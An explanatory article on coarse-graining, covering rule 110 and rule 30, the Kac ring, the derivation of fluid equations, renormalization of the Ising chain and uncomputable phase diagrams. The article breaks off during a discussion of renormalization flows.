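# Coarse-graining: predicting the large-scale behavior of systems whose details cannot be predicted

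## Microscopic rules, irreducible computation and coarse descriptions

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a system with a simpler one that merges many detailed states into one. For example, physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature instead of by its molecules. This is useful because the simpler description often makes prediction possible when the detailed one does not.

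One mole of air holds about 6 × 10²³ molecules. A full mechanical description needs at least six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity, or more than 10²⁴ in total. The molecules collide constantly, and every collision magnifies any error in those numbers, so nobody can track the molecules for long. But the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, gives the pressure p from just three measured numbers, the volume V, the amount of gas n in moles and the absolute temperature T. R is a constant, about 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. One mole at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre vessel has a pressure of about 100,000 pascals, roughly that of the atmosphere at sea level.

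The physicist Didier Sornette uses this example to dispute the popular idea that complex systems are inherently unpredictable. In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) argues that unpredictability depends on the level of description, and that people call complexity irreducible because they have failed to find the relevant variables. The gas example supports the first claim but does not quite support the second, since the gas law does not make the paths of the molecules any easier to calculate, and the example does not show that every system has a similar law.

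A microstate is the complete description of a system at one moment, down to every particle, cell or person. A macrostate keeps only some features, such as a density or a total, so it covers many microstates. The projection is the rule that assigns each microstate, or each block of cells, its coarse value. For example, a row of 100 cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 has 2¹⁰⁰ microstates, about 10³⁰. A projection that counts the 1s leaves only 101 macrostates, and the macrostate "fifty 1s" alone covers about 10²⁹ microstates. A different projection could divide the row into blocks of five and replace each block with its majority value, which keeps some information about where the 1s are.

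### Elementary cellular automata

Rows of 0s and 1s are also the setting in which researchers have studied these questions most precisely. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, according to one local rule. John von Neumann and Stanislas Ulam invented these systems in the 1940s, as Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, recounts. In an elementary cellular automaton the grid is a single row, each cell holds 0 or 1, and a cell's new value depends only on its present value and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can hold eight arrangements of 0s and 1s, so a table with eight entries states the whole rule. This is the table for rule 110:

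| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The name comes from reading the bottom row, 01101110, as a binary number, which equals 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2, or 110. Each of the eight entries can be 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced this numbering, which runs from 0 to 255.

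Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, reduces the table to two instructions. A 0 becomes a 1 if its right neighbour is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1s. All other cells stay as they are. If a row of 0s contains a single 1, that 1 stays at the first step because it has a 0 on each side, and the 0 to its left becomes a 1, giving 11. At the second step both 1s stay and the next 0 to the left becomes a 1, giving 111. At the third step the middle 1 becomes a 0 because it has a 1 on each side, and the next 0 to the left becomes a 1, giving 1101.

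```
start    0 0 0 0 1 0
step 1   0 0 0 1 1 0
step 2   0 0 1 1 1 0
step 3   0 1 1 0 1 0
step 4   1 1 1 1 1 0
```

Working by hand also shows how a coarse description can fail. Under rule 110, the pattern 11 becomes 111 after one step, while 101 becomes 1111. Both patterns start with two 1s, but one ends up with three and the other with four. The number of 1s therefore lacks closure, the property that a macrostate's future depends only on the macrostate.

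Wolfram ran many such rules from random starting rows, and Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, sorted the results into four classes:

- Class 1 rules drive the row to a uniform state. Rule 254, which turns a cell into a 1 unless it and both neighbours are 0s, is an example.
- Class 2 rules leave separate structures that stay fixed or repeat.
- Class 3 rules, such as rule 30, produce disorder that looks random.
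- Class 4 rules, such as rule 110, produce localized structures that can last a long time, travel and collide.

Disorder became more common as each cell responded to more cells. In one family of rules, Wolfram put 25% in class 3 when each cell responded to a neighbourhood of three cells, and 73% when it responded to seven. But Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, call this sorting somewhat subjective and know of no classification that everyone accepts.

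Wolfram also linked the classes to predictability. In class 1 the outcome does not depend on the starting row, and in class 2 a cell's value far in the future depends only on a limited stretch of that row. In class 3 it depends on more and more starting cells as time goes on, but Wolfram conjectured in 1984 that a simple algorithm might compute it from those cells. Only class 4 seemed to require full simulation. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) expected that most class 3 rules would have no shortcut either.

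Rule 90 shows that a cellular automaton can look disordered and still have a computational shortcut. It makes a cell 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ, and from a random starting row it produces class 3 disorder. Yet after 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 exactly when the starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right differ, so a single comparison gives its value without computing the steps in between.

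### Four obstacles to prediction

A system can be unpredictable for several reasons, which people often confuse. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) distinguish chaos, undecidability and computational irreducibility. Randomness is a fourth reason. The distinctions matter because these problems need different remedies.

Chaos is the exponential growth of small differences in the starting state. One example is a rule that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. Any error in the starting number doubles at every step, so someone who knows the start to ten decimal places can no longer predict the result after about 33 steps. Each tenfold improvement in precision extends the prediction by only three or four steps. Computing power doesn't limit the prediction, because the number after t steps is simply the fractional part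 of 2ᵗ times the starting number.

Computational irreducibility limits prediction in a different way. A system is computationally irreducible if no method finds its state after t steps much faster than running the t steps. Rule 30 is a candidate. It makes a cell 1 when exactly one of two things holds: the left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell and its right neighbour is 1. Better measurement doesn't help, because an observer can already know the starting row exactly. More computing power helps only by running the same steps faster. Griffeath and Moore's *Life Without Death is P-complete* gives the time needed for direct simulation, which for a one-dimensional row grows as t² on a serial computer and as t on a parallel one. A serial computer that is 100 times as fast can therefore simulate only ten times as many steps in the same time.

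A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. An example comes from the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton that the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only with two or three. Zwirn explains that no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Running a pattern for a billion steps settles the question if it dies out in that time, but a pattern that survives may still die later. Faster computers settle more cases this way but do not provide a general method, and better measurement would again not help.

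A question can also be undecidable only if it sets no limit on time or size. Wolfram points out that a finite grid has a finite number of possible states, so a long enough simulation always reveals a pattern's fate. Israeli and Goldenfeld use "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably because they take both to describe behaviour in the limit of infinite time. For forecasting, it is better to distinguish the two, because a plain simulation will find the state of rule 30 after a million steps, even though it may take a lot of computation.

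The last obstacle is plain randomness. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing about a radioactive atom's present state fixes when it will decay, so no amount of measurement or computing power would make that moment predictable. Physicists do know the probability very well, which is one half within each half-life. The roll of a fair die, which Sornette puts in the same category, probably belongs with chaos instead, since a tumbling die obeys ordinary mechanics and the face could in principle be predicted from a precise enough measurement of the throw.

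### What is conjecture and what is proved

The case for widespread irreducibility began with an argument Wolfram made about computers in 1985. He reasoned that a shortcut requires a more sophisticated calculation than the one the system performs. Some systems are universal, meaning that with a suitable starting state they can carry out any computation that any computer can. No computer is more sophisticated than that, so there should be no general shortcut for such systems. Wolfram suggested, without proof, that most physical questions may be irreducible in this way.

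Only a few automata have been proved universal. The best-known proof for an elementary rule is in Cook's *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, which confirmed Wolfram's conjecture that rule 110 is universal. The proof encodes a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a tape, in the starting row. In the version Cook published in 2009, the bits 01101001101000 appear at some step if and only if the encoded machine halts. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it halts, so none can determine for every starting row whether those bits will ever appear.

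Universality is not the same as irreducibility. The nearest proved result is in Neary and Woods (2006). *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* shows that predicting t steps of rule 110 is P-complete. This means an ordinary computer can solve the problem in a time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, and every other problem solvable within such a time can be translated into it. If many processors working together could predict rule 110 much faster than running it step by step, they could also greatly speed up the solution of all those problems, which most computer scientists doubt is possible. Wolfram doubts it too, but according to a note on Wolfram Science, the website of the book *A New Kind of Science*, there is no known way to establish this for certain.

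Some shortcuts are impossible. Neary and Woods also showed that rule 110 simulates Turing machines efficiently, so a general method whose work grew only with the number of digits in t would reduce enormous computations to small ones. The time hierarchy theorem, a basic result that computers can solve more problems when given more time, rules that out. It does not rule out smaller savings, such as from t² operations to t^1.5.

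Irreducibility has also been hard to define. If it means that a program must pass through every earlier state, then a program that passes through slightly altered copies of those states counts as a shortcut, which seems wrong. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore require only that every program pass through results from which the true earlier states can be recovered quickly, and they prove that no program can then be faster than the simulation. In 2023 Zwirn wrote that there was still no rigorous proof that rule 110 meets this definition.

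Less is known about rule 30, the standard example of an irreducible system. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered money for answers to three questions about the column of cells below a single starting 1: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether 0s and 1s occur equally often in it, and how much computation its nth cell requires. The column does not become periodic in the first billion steps. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column can settle permanently on 0 or on 1 if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of 1s. As of September 2026, it was still unknown whether a column could end up alternating between 0 and 1.

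### Three things to predict

All of this concerns the exact state. Someone may instead want the probability of each possible outcome, or a coarse quantity such as a pressure or the share of 1s in a row. Israeli and Goldenfeld, who searched for exact coarse versions of the elementary rules, observe that people usually need only coarse or statistical information.

The three are clearly distinct in Rule 30. If a fair coin decides each cell of the starting row, the possible starting rows and the histories that follow from them form an ensemble, a set of possible histories used to assign probabilities to outcomes. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that each cell then has probability exactly 1/2 of being 1 at every later step. The paper's proof relies on a lemma that fails when the quantities involved depend on one another, but the result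 is correct and can be proved by counting the blocks of cells that could have produced a given block one step earlier. The two rightmost cells of the earlier block can take any values, and the rule then fixes the others one by one from right to left, so every block has exactly four predecessors. If all blocks of the same length are equally likely before a step, they are therefore equally likely after it, and the same holds at the next step.

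The distribution is therefore known at every step, although nobody has a quick way to find the state. Predicting a coarse quantity such as the share of 1s takes almost no computation. In a stretch of a million cells, that share will lie within 0.001 of one half about 95 times in 100, whether at step ten or at step ten billion. This result depends on a random starting row. If the row starts with a single 1 instead, the long-run share of 1s in the central column is an open question, and Wolfram has offered a prize for answering it. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) studies that column in detail but does not answer the question. The predictability of rule 30 depends on the quantity and the starting conditions as much as on the rule.

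Depending on the goal, a person, an army or an AI system may need to know the exact state of the world at some later moment, only a coarse quantity, or only the odds of an outcome.

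## Why averages over many particles can be predicted

The pressure of a gas comes from an enormous number of molecular impacts. When many independent contributions add up, their irregularities largely cancel. The remaining irregularity is easier to calculate for a simpler quantity, the number of molecules in the left half of a box.

Suppose the box holds N molecules, and each one is in the left half with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Score a molecule 1 if it is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. The score always lies exactly 1/2 away from its mean of 1/2, so its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1/4. The variances of independent quantities add. The number on the left therefore has mean N/2 and variance N/4, and its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is √N/2. Dividing by the mean gives the relative fluctuation:

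(√N/2) ÷ (N/2) = 1/√N

With 100 molecules in a container, the left half typically holds 50, give or take 5, a fluctuation of 10%. About 0.4 litres of ordinary air holds 10²² molecules, and the fluctuation is then one part in a hundred billion (10⁻¹¹). The number on the left still varies by some 50 billion molecules, but no ordinary gauge would register so small a relative change. Physicists call such a quantity self-averaging, meaning its relative fluctuations shrink toward zero as the system grows.

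Large departures from the average are extremely rare. A 1% surplus of particles on the left would be a departure of a billion standard deviations, and its probability is below e^(−5 × 10¹⁷). Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, gives a ratio of about (1/2) to the power 10²³ for the whole gas gathering in one half.

### Correlated parts

All of this depends on independence. Suppose instead that each of N quantities has variance σ² and that every pair has the same correlation ρ, a number that is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 for quantities that move in perfect step. The variance of their sum then contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of their mean:

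Var(mean) = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first does not depend on N. The standard deviation of the mean therefore stays above σ√ρ no matter how many parts there are. With a correlation of 0.01, this lower limit is 10% of σ.

| Number of parts | Standard deviation of the mean, ρ = 0 | Standard deviation of the mean, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1σ | 0.141σ |
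| 10,000 | 0.01σ | 0.1005σ |
| 10²² | 10⁻¹¹σ | 0.1σ |

If every pair of parts has a correlation of 0.01, the average of 10²² parts is no steadier than the average of 100 independent ones, even though the correlation would be hard to notice in any single pair. Such a correlation usually comes from an influence that all the parts share. Averaging removes the variation peculiar to each part but not the variation they share, so shared shocks matter a lot for social totals.

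If the correlation differs from pair to pair, ρ is the average over all pairs, so it depends on how far correlations reach. Suppose each molecule has a correlation of 0.5 with ten neighbours and none with the rest. The variance of the mean is then 6σ²/N. Fluctuations in the mean are about 2.4 times as large as for independent molecules, but they still shrink as 1/√N.

Correlations can also be negative. The total energy of an isolated gas never changes, so a molecule can gain energy only if others lose it. The average correlation between the energies of two molecules is −1/(N − 1), and the formula gives a variance of zero for the average energy per molecule.

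### The Kac ring

Collisions between real molecules create correlations, so the square-root law is of little use without some reason to think that the molecules stay nearly independent as they move. In 1956 the mathematician Mark Kac introduced a toy model, now called the Kac ring, in which one can check this kind of assumption exactly.

In the version Chakraborty works through, N balls, each black or white, sit at N sites around a circle. Fixed markers sit on M of the N edges between neighbouring sites. At each step every ball moves one site clockwise, and a ball that crosses a marker changes colour. The rule involves no chance, and it is reversible because moving the balls anticlockwise takes the ring back through its earlier states.

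Let the macrostate be Δ, the number of black balls minus the number of white ones. If b black balls and w white balls are about to cross markers, the next value is Δ − 2(b − w). Two rings with the same Δ can have different values of b and w, so Δ lacks closure. To get an equation for Δ alone, one can assume that the colours are uncorrelated with the markers. A fraction μ = M/N of the balls of each colour is then about to cross a marker, b − w equals μΔ, and each step multiplies Δ by 1 − 2μ:

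Δ(t) = (1 − 2μ)ᵗ Δ(0)

With 10,000 balls, all black at first, and 1,000 markers, μ is 0.1, so Δ falls by 20% at each step, from 10,000 to 8,000 and then to 6,400. By step 20 it is about 115, close to the imbalance of about 100 expected from choosing each ball's colour by coin toss.

The exact behaviour is just as easy to work out. A ball has its starting colour whenever it has crossed an even number of markers. After 10,000 steps every ball has gone once round the ring and crossed all 1,000 markers, so every ball is black again, whereas the decay law gives a Δ of about 10⁻⁹⁶⁵. With an odd number of markers, all the balls would be white after 10,000 steps and black again after 20,000, so every ring is back in its starting state after 2N steps. In the example, Δ rises back through the same values it fell through, in reverse order. At step 9,999 each ball has one edge left to cross, and 1,000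 of those edges have markers, so 1,000 balls are white and Δ is already back at 8,000.

The assumption fails because a ball's colour depends on the markers it has crossed. Early in the lap, the colour is almost unrelated to the markers ahead. Near the end, the two are strongly related, because a white ball must still have an odd number of markers ahead and is therefore much more likely than a black ball to be about to cross one. The decay law is therefore accurate only while the balls have covered a small part of the ring.

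### Typical and special states

Even in the first few steps, the decay law does not hold for every arrangement of markers. *Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws* (2019) describes an exception in which every second edge has a marker and all the balls start with the same colour. After two steps each ball has crossed exactly one marker and changed colour, and after four steps each has changed back. The decay law, with μ = 1/2, predicts a permanent even mixture. But only two of the roughly 10³⁰⁰⁸ ways to place 5,000 markers on 10,000 edges have this pattern.

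*Time-Reversal and Entropy* states that the decay law holds for the vast majority of marker arrangements. *A rigourous demonstration of the validity of Boltzmann's scenario* (2017) gives an explicit bound on the exceptions. After about N^α steps, with α below 1, the probability that Δ still exceeds a given fraction of N shrinks exponentially in N^(1−α). Typicality means that a macroscopic law holds for all but a few of the microstates that fit a macrostate.

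Because the motion is reversible, there must be exceptions. If the ring with 1,000 markers runs for 20 steps and the balls then move anticlockwise, they are all black again after another 20 steps. Almost half the balls are white when the direction changes, so counting colours at that moment would reveal nothing unusual.

Fewer than one in 10⁸⁶ of the ways to colour 10,000 balls makes 60% or more of them black. The rule always turns different colourings into different colourings, so the starting colourings that lead to such an imbalance at step 20 cannot outnumber the colourings that have it. For a starting colouring picked at random, the chance that 60% or more of the balls are black at step 20, or at step 2,000, is therefore also below one in 10⁸⁶.

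This works even though the ring visits at most 20,000 of its roughly 10³⁰¹⁰ colourings. Chakraborty concludes that statistical mechanics does not need ergodicity, the property that a system's average over time equals its average over all accessible states.

The argument needs a reason to expect a typical starting state, and the meaning of "most microstates" depends on how we count them. The usual assumption for gases is that the particles start out independent. Dekkers and Landsman (2025), in *Irreversibility and randomness*, think this assumption lacks a justification, which they call a major open problem. In practice the assumption works very well for gases, partly because nobody can reverse 10²² velocities with the necessary precision. It would be less reliable for a system whose parts someone had deliberately arranged.

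### From colliding spheres to fluid equations

The counterpart of the decay law for a gas is an equation Ludwig Boltzmann published in 1872. It describes how the density of molecules with a given position and velocity changes over time. Collisions add molecules to a given velocity and remove others from it, at rates that depend on how often molecules with particular velocities meet. Calculating these rates exactly requires the joint distribution of pairs of molecules, which depends on that of triples, and so on up to the whole gas. Boltzmann avoided this chain by assuming that molecules about to collide are uncorrelated, so that the density of pairs is the product of two single-molecule densities. As in the ring, this assumption gives an irreversible law even though the underlying motion is reversible.

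A distribution over all positions and velocities is still far more detailed than a description of wind, but conservation laws allow a further reduction. A collision changes the velocities of two molecules but preserves their number, total momentum and total energy. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, explain that these quantities and their combinations are the only ones on which the collisions in Boltzmann's equation have no net effect. In three dimensions that leaves five numbers at each place: the density, the energy and three components of momentum. They change only when molecules carry them from one place to another, which is slow over any distance much longer than a molecule travels between collisions. Collisions erase most other features of the velocities quickly, since a molecule in ordinary air collides again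 after less than a billionth of a second.

The five conservation laws do not form a closed set of equations, because the flow of momentum and energy depends on the full distribution of velocities. Collisions drive the velocities at each place toward a bell curve, which is completely determined by the local density, mean velocity and temperature. In this state, called local equilibrium, pressure is proportional to density times temperature, as in the ideal gas law, and the conservation laws become the Euler equations, a closed set for a fluid without friction. Small departures from the bell curve add viscosity and heat conduction, which gives the Navier–Stokes equations. Even with a closed set of equations, a fluid can be hard to forecast, because its motion can be chaotic.

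### The theorem of Deng, Hani and Ma

In 1900 David Hilbert asked mathematicians to make the route from atoms to fluids rigorous. The hardest part was to prove that particles about to collide remain nearly uncorrelated. Oscar Lanford proved this for hard spheres in 1975, but only for a small fraction of the average time between a particle's collisions. In *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (2024), Deng, Hani and Ma extended the proof to any period over which Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution, for spheres in unlimited space. In *Hilbert's Sixth Problem* (2025), they proved the same for a periodic box, where a particle that leaves on one side re-enters on the other. They combined this with earlier work deriving fluid equations from Boltzmann's equation, and so derived the compressible Euler equations and an incompressible form of the Navier–Stokes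 equations from Newton's laws. Yu Deng received a Fields Medal in 2026, and Kenig's *On particles and waves* (2026) describes the work on gases as the solution of a 120-year-old conjecture.

The main difficulty was recollisions, in which two particles meet after they have already affected each other, directly or through other particles. In a box this can happen any number of times. The proof represents each possible history of collisions as a diagram, in which recollisions appear as closed loops. Bodineau and colleagues explain that in the 2024 version, each additional loop multiplies the number of possible diagrams by at most a power of |log ε|, where ε is the diameter of a sphere, but reduces their probability by a power of ε. When ε is small enough, the reduction in probability outweighs the increase in the number of diagrams.

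The theorem applies to a dilute gas. The number of spheres N grows and their diameter ε shrinks while α = Nε², which sets the collision rate, stays constant. The spheres fill a share of the box proportional to Nε³ = αε, which goes to zero. To reach the fluid equations, α must then grow as well, but only very slowly, because the proof requires the product of α and the elapsed time to stay well below √(log |log ε|). For a box of air one metre wide, with the width as the unit of length, ε is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and α is a few million, but √(log |log ε|) is only about 1.8. The theorem therefore establishes what happens in the limit but gives no usable error estimate for a real room. Deng and colleagues expect that the √(log |log ε|) bound would be difficult to improve with their methods.

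Within the limit, the result holds for as long as the fluid equations have a smooth solution, which excludes shock waves. The starting positions and velocities are random and independent, except that spheres may not overlap, and the density, velocity and temperature of the gas converge in probability to the values in the fluid equations. Special states can still be exceptions. Dekkers and Landsman point out that if all the velocities are reversed, particles about to collide are likely to be correlated, and Boltzmann's equation fails.

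Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, accepts the mathematics but disputes that it solves Hilbert's problem. One objection is that a gas whose particles fill a vanishing fraction of its volume is not a real fluid. The theorem's scope is limited in this way, and the 2024 paper itself specifies a rarefied gas of hard spheres. But that doesn't mean the equations describe no real continuum. The molecules in ordinary air fill less than a thousandth of its volume, and engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to calculate how air flows around a wing.

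Gao also argues that the proof contradicts its own assumption, but this objection fails because the gas in the theorem remains dilute throughout. Gao's reasoning is that frequent collisions would require a dense gas, in which recollisions make Boltzmann's assumption false. That would be a problem if α grew while ε stayed the same, but in the theorem α grows so slowly that αε still goes to zero.

Water obeys the same Navier–Stokes equations as slow-moving air, with a different density and viscosity, even though its molecules are in constant contact and attract one another strongly. But Bodineau and colleagues write that deriving fluid equations directly, without assuming low density, is far from understood, and that complete proofs exist only for models in which the motion itself includes randomness. There has been more progress on the forces between particles in a dilute gas. *Long time derivation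 of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (2026) extends the derivation beyond hard spheres to particles with short-range forces.

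## Renormalization: which details fade at large scales, and when the result cannot be computed

At large scales, most of the differences between water and air molecules disappear. Renormalization is a method for working out which details disappear.

Each step of the method coarse-grains the system by replacing small groups of particles with single ones, then rescales it by measuring distances in units of the new, larger spacing. After rescaling, the coarse system looks like the original with different interaction strengths, which physicists call couplings. Repeating the step moves the couplings along a path called the flow. A fixed point is a set of couplings that a step leaves unchanged. Kenneth Wilson turned this idea into a general method in the early 1970s, building on work by Leo Kadanoff and others.

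### The Ising chain

The simplest example is the Ising chain, a model of a magnet in which each atom in a row has a spin of +1 or −1. Neighbouring spins have less energy when they agree. Each pair of neighbours contributes a factor of e^K to the probability of a configuration if they agree and e^(−K) if they differ. The coupling K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature, so a cold chain has a large K.

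Consider three spins in a row and remove the middle one by adding up the probabilities of its two values. If the outer spins agree, the middle one either agrees with both or differs from both, and the total is e^(2K) + e^(−2K). If the outer spins differ, the middle one always agrees with one and differs from the other, and the total is 1 + 1 = 2. The outer spins therefore behave as if they had a direct coupling K′, where

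e^(2K′) = (e^(2K) + e^(−2K)) / 2

This rearranges to tanh K′ = tanh² K, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. A removed spin affects only its two neighbours, so the same calculation works for every second spin at once. The result is exactly an Ising chain with half as many spins and coupling K′.

| Steps | Original spacings between remaining neighbours | Coupling K | Correlation between remaining neighbours, tanh K |
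|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

Spins 16 places apart are almost independent. At large enough scales, the chain looks like a row of coin tosses, as it would at infinite temperature. Repeated coarse-graining moves every chain above absolute zero toward the fixed point at K = 0. A colder chain takes more steps to approach it, since a large K falls by only about 0.35 per step, but the chain never becomes a permanent magnet. All the spins stay aligned only at absolute zero, where K is infinite.

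Because the spins are correlated only over short distances, fluctuations in the average spin still shrink as 1/√N. With K = 1, the fluctuations are about 2.7 times as large as for independent spins.

### Relevant and irrelevant parameters

In two or three dimensions, removing spins creates new couplings between more distant spins and among groups of four or more, so physicists have to follow many couplings at once, usually with approximations. The flow also has a new fixed point at a finite coupling. On a square lattice, a magnet with K below about 0.441 flows toward independent spins, and one with K above that value flows toward full alignment. At exactly this critical value, the magnet flows to the new fixed point, where patches of aligned spins occur at every size.

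Near a fixed point, each renormalization step multiplies a parameter's small departure from its fixed-point value by a constant factor. A parameter is relevant if its departure grows and irrelevant if it shrinks. *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (Watson, Onorati and Cubitt, 2021) also defines a parameter as marginal if its departure settles at a constant.

In the three-dimensional Ising model, each doubling of the scale multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by about 3 and the slowest-fading irrelevant departure by about 0.56. After ten doublings, the distance from the critical temperature has grown about 60,000-fold and the irrelevant departure has shrunk to 0.3% of its original size. An external magnetic field is the other relevant parameter, so an experimenter must tune both temperature and field to reach the critical point, although some slowly driven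 systems seem to reach a similar state without tuning.

### What fluids and magnets share

Universality means that systems with different microscopic rules have the same large-scale behaviour. (The term is unrelated to the universal computers described earlier.) This happens when the parameters that distinguish the systems are irrelevant, so the systems flow to the same fixed point.

The best evidence comes from critical points. As a liquid and its vapour approach their critical temperature T_c, the difference between their densities vanishes in proportion to (T_c − T)^β, where β is a critical exponent. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim compared eight substances, including neon, xenon and methane, and found that β was close to 1/3 in all of them. In 1962 Peter Heller and George Benedek found nearly the same exponent in manganese difluoride, a magnetic crystal whose neighbouring spins point in opposite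 directions. There the vanishing quantity is the magnetization of every second site. Later measurements and calculations gave more precise values:

| System | β |
|---|---|
| Fluids such as xenon, measured | about 0.33 |
| Iron difluoride, whose spins point along one axis, measured | about 0.325 |
| Three-dimensional Ising model, calculated | 0.326 |
| Europium oxide, whose spins can point in any direction, measured | about 0.37 |
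| Two-dimensional Ising model, exact | 0.125 |

A fluid can resemble a magnet because a small region of it is either dense or thin, much as a spin is either up or down. The exponent depends on the number of dimensions and the number of directions in which a spin can point, but not on the shape of the molecules or the exact forces between them, provided the forces are short-range.

Universality does not predict the critical temperature, which is about 290 kelvin for xenon and 78 kelvin for iron difluoride. Even in Ising models with the same interaction strength, the critical temperature is 1.6 times as high on a triangular lattice as on a square one, although the exponents are identical. The constant of proportionality in the power law also varies between materials. Anyone who needs these numbers has to measure them or calculate them from the microscopic details.

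### A magnet that computes

In most systems that physicists study, the flow is simple enough to follow to a fixed point. But researchers have also designed systems whose large-scale behaviour no algorithm can determine. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of the magnetization of a two-dimensional Ising lattice. The lattice is infinite, but its interactions repeat from block to block, so a finite list describes them. It is at absolute zero, in a ground state (a configuration with the lowest possible energy).

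The construction begins with small groups of spins that act as logic gates. The simplest is a wire, which copies a value from one spin to the next. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (Gu and Perales, 2012) gives a wire the energy b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are the two spins, written as 0 or 1. This energy is 0 if the spins agree and 1 if they differ, so they agree in the ground state. Other groups act as NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Wires and NAND gates are enough for any logical calculation, and another type of gate lets signals cross on a flat lattice.

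Gu and colleagues then arrange the gates so that each row of blocks computes the next state of a cellular automaton from the row before. A magnetic field along one edge sets the starting row, and the ground state of the rest of the lattice encodes the automaton's entire history, one time step per row.

Next they choose an automaton that can run any program and in which the program's result affects the share of living cells over the whole history. The result has to spread, because a computation confined to a small region would not change an average over an infinite lattice. A program could, for example, set off growth that fills a fixed share of the lattice.

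The wires and gates also contribute to the magnetization, which could hide the result. The original design includes blocks that copy each cell's value for use by its neighbours. Gu and colleagues replace these with "magnifier" blocks, which also copy the value but contain a large area of spins that are all 1 if the cell is alive and all 0 if it is dead. Large enough magnifiers dominate the lattice's magnetization, which then indicates whether more than half the cells in the history are alive. An algorithm that could always compute the magnetization could therefore solve an undecidable problem about the program. With different magnifiers, the same argument applies to correlations between spins and to the number of ground states.

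Averaging over infinitely many spins does not help here, because they all share the influence of one program.

### An uncomputable phase diagram

A phase diagram shows which phase a material is in for each value of a parameter such as pressure or field strength. Bausch, Cubitt and Watson (2021), in *Uncomputability of Phase Diagrams*, constructed a quantum model on a square lattice whose diagram no algorithm can compute. It has one continuous parameter, φ, and two phases. In the gapped phase, the sites are uncorrelated and it takes at least a fixed amount of energy to excite the system. In the gapless phase, an arbitrarily small amount is enough in the infinite lattice, and correlations fade only slowly with distance. The construction has four steps:

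1. The parameter φ enters the interactions as an angle. A quantum algorithm reads its binary digits, and a Turing machine runs with the position of the first 1 as its input.
2. The lowest-energy state of a line of sites contains every step of this computation in superposition. The line has extra energy if the machine does not halt in the space available. This penalty shrinks as the line gets longer, so a single long line could not separate the two phases in an infinite system.
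3. To fix this, other interactions act like tiles with matching edges and divide the lattice into equal squares, each with a copy of the computation along its top edge. A simpler computation inside each square measures its size and sets a small energy bonus. If the machine halts, a square just large enough for it to do so has negative energy, and the total energy falls without limit as more squares are added. If the machine never halts, no square has negative energy.
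4. Every site also has an alternative state with zero energy and no computation. After a small shift in the energies, the whole lattice takes this state if the machine never halts, which gives the gapped phase. If the machine halts, the computing state has less energy, and an additional set of interactions makes it gapless.

The two phases are easy to tell apart, because the share of sites in the alternative state is 1 in the gapped phase and 0 in the gapless one. Earlier undecidability results applied only to isolated values of the parameter. In this model the phase stays the same over whole intervals of φ, so the difficulty does not come from having to know φ with infinite precision.

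Even a simple phase diagram can be uncomputable. The model in *Chaitin Phase Transition* (2024) has a single transition between two phases, which occurs at Chaitin's constant, the probability that a universal Turing machine halts on a random program. No algorithm can compute this number to arbitrary precision.

### Flows that separate without warning

Renormalization does not get around this problem. Watson and colleagues worked out the flow for an earlier model, published by Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf in 2015. That model also contains copies of a computation, but halting carries an energy penalty, so the system is in the gapped phase if the machine halts and the gapless phase if it runs forever.

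The tiles in this model form a pattern of squares nested inside larger squares, with a computation along the top of each. Larger squares have room for longer computations. A renormalization step merges each block of two by two sites into one. Watson and colleagues found 56 such blocks that fit together by the same rules as the 56 original tiles, so the step produces the same pattern without the smallest squares. They also shortened the computations by merging sites in pairs and discarding states with too much energy. The energy of the removed squares goes into a coupling called τ₂.

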